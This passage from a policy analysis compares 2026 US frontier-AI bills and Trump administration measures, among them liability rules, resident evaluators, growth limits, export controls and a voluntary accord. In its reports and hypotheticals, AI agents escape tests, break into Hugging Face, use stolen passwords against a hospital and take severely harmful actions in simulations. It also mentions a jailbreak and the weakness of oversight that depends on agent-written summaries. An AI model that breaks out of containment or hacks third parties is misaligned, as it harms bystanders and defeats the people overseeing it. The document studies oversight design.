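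The criminal half of the Hawley-Murphy bill is harder to defend. Murphy said that executives should develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley had earlier described a law that would cover companies that know their agents can commit crimes. The bill also covers companies that only had reason to know, which comes close to jailing people for carelessness. It would be fairer to keep the lower standard for damages and require actual knowledge for a conviction.

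### Testing before release or liability afterwards

Testing works best on abilities that can be observed in a laboratory, such as writing malware or explaining how to make a pathogen. Liability is nearly useless for the worst of these, because no company could pay for the damage of an epidemic and compensation can't undo deaths.

Tests are much less likely to catch harm that depends on circumstances. A federal tester examining one copy of a model would probably have missed both the message board that OpenAI's agents shared and the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect, as they did that summer, so the Energy Department would need better containment than OpenAI had. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended at the hearing that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, which would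 catch more harm than a single examination just before release.

Liability applies wherever the harm happens, whether a bad model, an open connection or a careless customer caused it. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows more than a regulator does. This matters because people can no longer watch everything agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the same hearing that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A company that expects to pay for a missed intrusion has good reason to buy a better monitor.

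Victims can sue only if they know what happened, and two of Anthropic's victims did not know until the company told them. Near misses cost the company nothing. Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that courts are "fundamentally reactive", so developers need a legal duty to prevent harm. That argument is about children's safety, but the same reasoning applies here.

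Testing could also help injured parties prove liability. If federal testers had warned Calder that its model would use stolen passwords, the hospital could easily use their report to prove that Calder knew. But under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the tests can be classified and the report goes to the developer, so the hospital might never see it. Congress could let courts use the reports under seal. Hawley has sponsored both the testing bill and the liability bill but has not explained how they would work together.

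Testing makes a company wait, for 45 days under Warner's bill and for an unknown time under Hawley and Blumenthal's. Liability imposes no wait, but it makes companies more cautious and their insurance more expensive, and each company decides for itself how much to slow down. Liability burdens small developers most, because they could not absorb a $4 million judgment as easily as Calder could. On the whole, a senator who wants safer agents but fears losing time to China should prefer liability to testing.

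Few of Hawley's Republican colleagues made that distinction at the hearing. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Rick Scott of Florida warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the country had to stay competitive. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had already said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". These are arguments against rules in general, and it is hard to see how making a company pay damages for hacking a hospital would help China. Thune disagrees with his colleagues even about stricter rules, and told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the race.

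On paper, both of Hawley's approaches would also apply to Chinese developers. The testing bill would prohibit any "person" from releasing an untested model into American commerce, though officials could do little about weights that people download from abroad. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States, which should make them easier to sue, but collecting damages would still be difficult.

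## The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is a House proposal that followed the midterm elections. It combines testing and liability, which Hawley kept in separate bills, and would let the federal government limit how fast a company's AI improves. Its sponsors are Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, the two Democrats behind the March transparency bill, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

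The three published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the text on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The text is still a discussion draft, and Beyer said the sponsors were taking advice from experts and working with the committees that would handle the bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so to have a real chance, the bill would have to be introduced in the next one.

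In March, Beyer and Jacobs wanted developers to publish information about their models, but by November they wanted federal evaluators working inside the companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself," and gives the summer's break-ins as the reason.

### Evaluators inside the companies

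Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison for the newsletter Transformer, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills on frontier models. Under the act, government evaluators would test a model before its developer released it to customers (external deployment) and before the developer's own staff used it (internal deployment). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would restrict only release.

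The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, especially because many of them would hope to work for the companies later.

Unlike the METR and Redwood reviewers, who had six days at OpenAI and a list of questions the company had agreed to, resident evaluators wouldn't need an invitation and would be there before anything went wrong. An evaluator who had talked both to the OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in May and to the staff who repaired the crashed system in July might have connected the two events. The test before internal deployment would probably have helped less, because the agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

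The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet government safety standards before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This differs greatly from the FRONTIER Act, under which Calder, the hypothetical developer used to illustrate that bill, could release a model that its own verifier considered unsafe.

Writing such a standard is hard. Suppose CAISI decided that a model may take a severely harmful action in no more than 1% of simulated break-ins. Anthropic's two newest models would have failed, since they took such actions in about 30% of runs when the company simulated the Mythos 5 incident. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 runs with no failures. For a standard of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way outside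 of testing. A standard could instead require precautions, such as live monitoring of every agent. Inspectors can check those more easily, but a model could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous.

### Emergency orders, penalties and lawsuits

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law. Jacobs describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It is much narrower than the authority in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an agent that merely pursued an unintended goal could trigger an order.

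The sponsors also promise due process. This should mean that a company under a halting order learns the reasons, can answer them, and gets a prompt hearing from someone other than the official who signed the order. Due process matters most at the start, because the emergency power would take effect long before the standards, and for many months the Secretary would decide what counts as dangerous without any federal standard. An expiry date would be a sensible protection. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days.

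Civil penalties would back up the other rules, but frontier developers spend so much that small penalties might not deter them. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, ignoring a rule for three months would cost Calder about $90 million, or 0.6% of the $15 billion it has spent on AI. A company that expected to gain a few months on its rivals might choose to pay the penalty.

The liability rule could cost a company far more. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this regime "ambitious". In the earlier hospital example, a billing company's agent, running on Calder's model, crashed the emergency department's system. The hospital is a third party and nobody intended the crash, so it would have a claim against Calder. On that description, the claim doesn't seem to depend on how much care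 Calder took. If so, the rule is close to the strict liability that Paul Ohm recommended to the Senate. It also goes further than Hawley and Murphy's bill, under which Calder could defend itself by showing that it had reasonable safeguards.

Calder's liability depends largely on whose intention counts. If a criminal told Calder's model to attack the hospital, the criminal intended the damage and Calder did not. A court that asked only about the developer's intention would make Calder pay for deliberate misuse by strangers. Calder would probably respond by restricting what all its customers can do with the model, including the security companies that use such models for defence.

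### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The most novel provision concerns recursive self-improvement. CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

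Suppose Calder's next model takes 12 months to build, and each new model does enough of the research to cut the time needed for the following one by 30%. The second model takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. The eighth takes only about a month, and Calder finishes it just under 38 months after starting the first. Real progress would be less regular, because a training run takes time however clever the researchers are.

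Suppose CAISI limits Calder to one such step every six months. The limit has no effect on the first two successors, which already take longer than that. From the third one on, every step takes six months, and Calder reaches its eighth successor after about 56 months, nearly 19 months later than without the limit. Almost all of the delay comes when the models are improving fastest.

Supporters and opponents could both cite this example. An evaluator can't seriously examine a new model every month, and people inside Calder would struggle to understand one system before the next arrived. But a competitor that started level with Calder and faced no limit would be far ahead by the end, and an American law can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. The race argument applies to this provision more directly than to anything else in the bills of 2026. Other limits would slow developers less. Two days before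 the draft appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

Any such limit requires measuring the rate of growth, which is hard. CAISI would need a scale, but a test stops distinguishing between the best models once they all pass it. A company near its limit would also have a reason to test its model carelessly and report a low score. Inputs are easier to check because computing power comes from large data centres that inspectors could meter, so CAISI could cap how much of it Calder uses for research. But Calder's agents would be looking for ways to get a better model out of the same computing power, and the better they were at this, the less the cap would slow the company. CAISI would probably need to limit both growth and inputs.

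The rule on human oversight could be trivial or severe, depending on the level CAISI chose. If Calder's agents proposed 20,000 experiments a day and a person had to spend 15 minutes approving each one, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day. Calder's 200 researchers, working eight hours each and doing nothing else, could manage 1,600 hours, enough for 6,400 experiments, so the rule would cut Calder's research by about two thirds. If researchers reviewed only one experiment in twenty, they would need just 250 hours, but 19,000 experiments a day would run without review.

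It would probably make more sense to require human approval for the few decisions that matter most, such as starting a large training run or changing how the next model learns. That would take little of Calder's time, but the people approving the decisions would still depend on summaries the agents wrote, which is the weak point of any oversight rule. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for the auditing group AVERI, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

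All of this would be at CAISI's discretion. An administration that disliked limits could leave the power unused, and the next one could apply it strictly. Companies couldn't plan around a rule like that, and the public couldn't rely on it.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is promoting a milder bill. According to his office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The bill is a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, some of them chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring alone wouldn't slow developers down, but CAISI can't limit how fast these capabilities grow until it can measure their growth, so Congress could reasonably pass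 this bill first.

### The MONITOR Act and licensing

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a different approach in the Senate, the MONITOR Act, in the same week that the SAFE AI Act's draft text appeared. Schiff's bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private verifiers doing the testing. It has no Republican sponsor, although Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

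| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) has not joined |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Do federal safety standards bind? | Yes | In effect, because release needs approval | No |
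| Who can block a release | Commerce Secretary | The new Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | No date in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | In the July version, rules within 180 days and verifiers about a year later |

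When the regulator is slow, a licensing rule prevents a company from releasing its model, while a power to block releases lets the company go ahead unless the law also requires testing to be finished first. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is short of staff, but it costs companies more. It also gives an administration an easy way to hurt a company it dislikes, since officials can hold up a licence by doing nothing. A fixed deadline and a quick appeal would reduce that danger.

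Some Democrats want to go further than Schiff's bill and license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would bar AI companies valued at $1 billion or more from operating without congressional approval, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. The charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Congress has moved slowly on AI, so relying on it to charter individual companies looks unworkable.

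All three bills in the table would leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day the SAFE AI Act's outline came out, Trahan published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that describes it as a federal floor. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-ranking post the day before, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal floor.

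Companies still want uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that companies needed one consistent standard across all 50 states, and argued that differing state definitions and duties cost small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good answer because a demanding federal standard would give states less reason to add their own rules and give companies most of the uniformity they want.

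### The 18-month wait and the shortage of evaluators

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, since most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, which would be fast for Congress, they would begin on 1 January 2029, 19 days before Trump's term ends. Trump's administration would have the emergency power but would leave nearly all of the testing to its successor. AI changes a lot in that much time, and AP notes that two years ago people knew it mainly for looking things up and making images.

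Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could apply them. Getting private verifiers working under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken about as long. The rest of the bill doesn't need to wait. Companies already publish safety frameworks under California's law and could report incidents to the federal government within months. State laws would cover part of the gap in the meantime.

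Hiring may take longer than 18 months. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI test models before release, but that developers be allowed to go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The same applies to evaluators inside companies, since one federal official can barely supervise a company with a thousand agents at work.

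The cost is manageable. Ten evaluators at each of the roughly five frontier laboratories the institute counts would cost $15 million a year, assuming $300,000 per evaluator including overheads. That is one and a half times CAISI's present budget. Recruiting them is harder, because the companies pay much more and the quick removal of Collin Burns will not encourage applicants from industry.

The private verifiers that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use are not bound by the government's pay limits, but that system would also have to be built from nothing. The institute thinks that with so few laboratories building advanced models, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That favours the SAFE AI Act as long as the number stays small. If cheaper training let fifty companies build such models, the government would probably need private help.

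### Objections that the bills go too far or not far enough

The Washington Examiner reported in June that industry had already objected to a milder proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, over its "aggressive auditing regime" and the data developers would have to share. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government staff at developers' offices. According to AP, Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

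Maloy argues that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Jacobs says the bill can adapt as technology changes, so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". These are good arguments for testing, but they are less convincing on the growth limits, because adaptability there means leaving the decision to officials. CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. An administration that had called Anthropic "radical left" would get evaluators inside that company and a say in how fast its models could improve. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish its reasons for each limit.

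Other critics want much stricter limits. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He was responding to Amodei, but his objection also applies to a bill that would only slow such systems down. Irreplaceable, a new group modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, launched a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

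A pause would solve the problem of the 18 months, but the same Congress and president would have to approve a separate law for it. In the short run, the emergency orders are the part of the SAFE AI Act closest to what these critics want. Beyer says Congress must act "swiftly" and "get it right". Doing both is hard, but letting the simplest duties start early would help.

### One Republican from Utah

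Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, so the FRONTIER Act might regain him as a co-sponsor. From January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Maloy or Obernolte, but Maloy's support does little to win the Republican votes they would need in the Senate.

In early August, Maloy had put forward another AI bill, which Deseret News' *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) covered. Utah's legislature had considered its own frontier AI law in the winter, HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but died after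 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

Voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's position. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though local issues may explain some of that margin. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the legislation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked most of it, but the SAFE AI Act would let Utah enact it wherever it went further than the federal rules. Maloy has stressed that the bill "leaves room for Utah". This is a conservative argument about states' rights that other Republicans could adopt without defending a new federal regulator.

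Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. That framework asks Congress to protect children and intellectual property, hold down electricity costs, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. These goals have little to do with rogue agents, so Democrats would be adding Trump's priorities to a safety bill in the hope that he accepts the rest. Daniels warns that they may struggle to do this while convincing their constituents that a bill addresses all their concerns.

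### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Republicans interested in such bills can now join the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties formed in November. Its co-chairs are Whitesides, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members have joined. The caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, and it plans to help write and advance bills.

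Among the co-chairs, Beyer sponsors the SAFE AI Act, Whitesides the monitoring bill, and Moran the AI Incident Reporting Act and, with Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran is probably the best placed of the three to win votes from his fellow Republicans. In an essay for Transformer's series on the 2028 election, he argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

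The caucus also intends to act as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. After the Hugging Face break-in, members wrote separate letters to the companies, so a standing group could save time. But a caucus is a voluntary association that can't subpoena a company or hold a markup, and a developer could decline to answer its questions.

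Congress could instead create a special committee for AI, but some senior Democrats are resisting the idea. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. Without a special committee, a bill as broad as the SAFE AI Act could get caught between several committees, as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft could have.

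## The Trump administration's approach: early access, restrictions and a voluntary accord

While members of Congress drafted bills, the Trump administration made AI policy with the powers it already had. Its starting point was the race with China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July under the heading "Winning the Race," was the first full statement of this approach. It opens with a quotation from Trump calling it "a national security imperative" for the country to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

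*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In practice, that meant repealing rules that slow AI companies, speeding up permits for data centres, and persuading allies to buy American systems. The plan also advised agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal AI funding, so a state with strict rules might receive less.

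To address the dangers, the plan called for CAISI to test the best models for national security risks in partnership with the companies that build them, and for the government to fund research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it gave no agency the power to require a test, and it did not propose to follow voluntary cooperation with binding rules. The Biden administration had also relied on promises from companies, but the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

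### The June order

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack well enough to alarm the government, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the response. Officials drafted an order that would have let the government examine new models for up to 90 days before wider release. Trump pulled it in May amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides then persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. He signed a shorter version on 2 June.

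The signed order allows 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30-day figure looks like the result of bargaining, and it is close to the 30 to 60 days in Gottheimer's House bill and the 45-day minimum in Warner's Senate bill. The main difference from the bills is that companies can refuse under Trump's order.

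Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well a model can attack computers. If Calder, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, has nearly finished a model that might qualify, it can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If the model does, Calder can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Officials help Calder choose the partners. Calder can then release the model to the public whenever it likes.

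The order has gaps. Its test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be reviewed unless it was also strong at hacking. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they find something alarming, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It names no role for CAISI, which already tested frontier models for the government, and CAISI's parent agency is only one of several that the security agencies consult.

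Even so, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as the biggest federal intervention in the industry up to then, a judgement that was out of date ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by asking for a stricter one. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers.

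Two days later, officials asked Amodei to voluntarily withdraw Anthropic's own Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify cutting off every customer. A senior White House official later told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

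The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time who was foreign, so it turned off Fable and Mythos for everybody that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

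The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security concluded that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters suit physical goods, since a chipmaker knows where each shipment goes, but a company that answers millions of questions a day online usually doesn't know its users' nationalities.

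Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled "technology" if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. An essay in the Harvard Law Review rejected this theory because the letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers could help develop.

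The essay also argues that using a model isn't the same as receiving it. Export rules distinguish between a program that a customer can run and its source code. Selling the program doesn't count as releasing the code, even though a skilled customer might laboriously work out some of it. Similarly, a foreign customer could try to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay questions why that possibility should turn ordinary access into a controlled release. This argument seems strong, but a court is unlikely to settle it soon because the 2018 act exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies.

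Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued, claiming that the restrictions caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the legal basis for the restrictions and a date for restoring access. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls.

The objections came from people who rarely agree about AI. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings and thought the supposed attackers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI." Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of federal oversight, criticizes the administration for bypassing its own voluntary framework in favor of "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had." Dean Ball, the main author of the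 2025 Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the rules for getting approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself."

The administration had a case. If Fable really gave strangers a serious hacking tool, each day of waiting could do irreversible damage, and Anthropic had refused the gentler option. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the issue "serious" but said Anthropic could easily resolve it. However, outsiders can't verify the hacking claim, because the government never published its evidence.

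The administration's negotiating position also shifted. White House officials first told WIRED that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely in a letter. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. By then Anthropic had blocked the one jailbreak that started the dispute and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. These steps were much less than the guarantee officials had demanded. Lutnick added that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate."

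The models were unavailable for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks and of proportionate remedies. The episode also complicates the race argument. The administration opposed the frontier AI bills in Congress for slowing the industry, but it took two of the country's best models off the market by letter, while none of the bills had become law or interrupted an American developer's sales.

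### How voluntary the review is

At the end of June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had not planned a limit, but it agreed to offer the models at first only to a small group of American companies and organisations that the White House had vetted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a leaked memo that this wasn't the company's "preferred" method and that he hoped for something more "sustainable".

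| What the government asked for | The company's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models for up to 30 days | The companies at an August meeting agreed | Officials may review models under unpublished terms |
| Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Export controls, and 18 days without either model |
| OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Yes | A small group of vetted customers got it first |

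*License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, examines how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Anthropic. The June order contains no penalty for refusing, so Calder could decline to show the government its model. But Calder's managers would know that the Commerce Department can send a letter the same afternoon, and that a court probably wouldn't help them in time. The government also buys a lot of AI, and in June Trump signed a memorandum requiring military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Many people read it as a reference to Anthropic.

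This evidence is limited because the controls followed a refusal to withdraw a model already on sale, not a refusal to give early access. The review framework didn't yet exist, and CAISI had apparently tested at least one of the Anthropic models with the company's cooperation. Nobody has shown that the government punished a developer merely for declining a review, and two cases in one month don't establish a rule. The review is probably best described as voluntary until officials become worried about a particular model.

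Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials presented the framework to leading companies at the White House on 4 August and didn't plan to publish it. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either phrase. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.

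The framework is stricter than the order in one respect. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's own employees have limited access to it. Most oversight proposals have ignored companies' internal use of their models. These limits would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, because the framework doesn't cover early versions.

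Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This may spare smaller American developers some trouble, although some of them fear that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, but their developers would have little reason to submit them to a voluntary American review anyway.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Lori Trahan said AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency. Thierer and Trahan disagree about how much regulation the country needs, but both could argue more effectively about a published rule. A formal licensing system, such as the one in Adam Schiff's MONITOR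 Act, would at least come from a statute that Congress had debated.

### Trump's September statements and China

On 14 September, with the summer's break-ins still in the news, Trump responded to calls for new laws in a series of posts. He said the government's existing powers were enough, called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and argued that restrictions would help China. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, although Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all supported slowing down.

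Trump explained the claim about existing powers two weeks later, telling reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His June order had directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That priority probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which no person seems to have intended.

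Other existing powers are more useful than Trump's critics tend to admit. Bank regulators acted on AI-driven hacking months before the White House did, as PYMNTS' *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes, and the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. Such rules strengthen the likely victims, but they put the cost on the banks and do nothing about the developer whose agent got loose. Export control law is the power that does reach developers, but events in June showed how crude it is.

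The "hoax" remark is easier to defend if it refers only to an AI takeover, since a person can doubt that one will ever happen and still want companies to stop their agents from hacking strangers. Trump seems to have held roughly this view by the end of September, when he signed a document asking companies to prevent such hacking.

Trump's position on China is harder to follow. The US and Chinese governments agreed in November 2023 on the need to address AI's risks, and their officials then began formal talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. After that meeting, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path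 Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would work on the safety of its own systems. This requires much less trust than a joint regime. But in September, despite the progress at the summit, Trump refused to work with China on AI safety.

The refusal weakens his argument. If American rules are dangerous because China won't follow them, the natural remedy is to find out which rules China would accept. A hawk could object that China might sign an agreement and cheat, and that nobody can reliably inspect another country's data centres. That is a serious objection to a treaty limiting how fast AI improves, but a weaker one to exchanging information about agents that escape from tests, since neither government gains from being hacked by accident. Parallel work would also commit the United States to very little if the talks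 failed.

### The White House Accord

When Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at dinner, and the two came up with the idea of an industry pledge. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites Semafor and Politico reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. On 29 September, about a week after the dinner, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

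The text fits on a page. A company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
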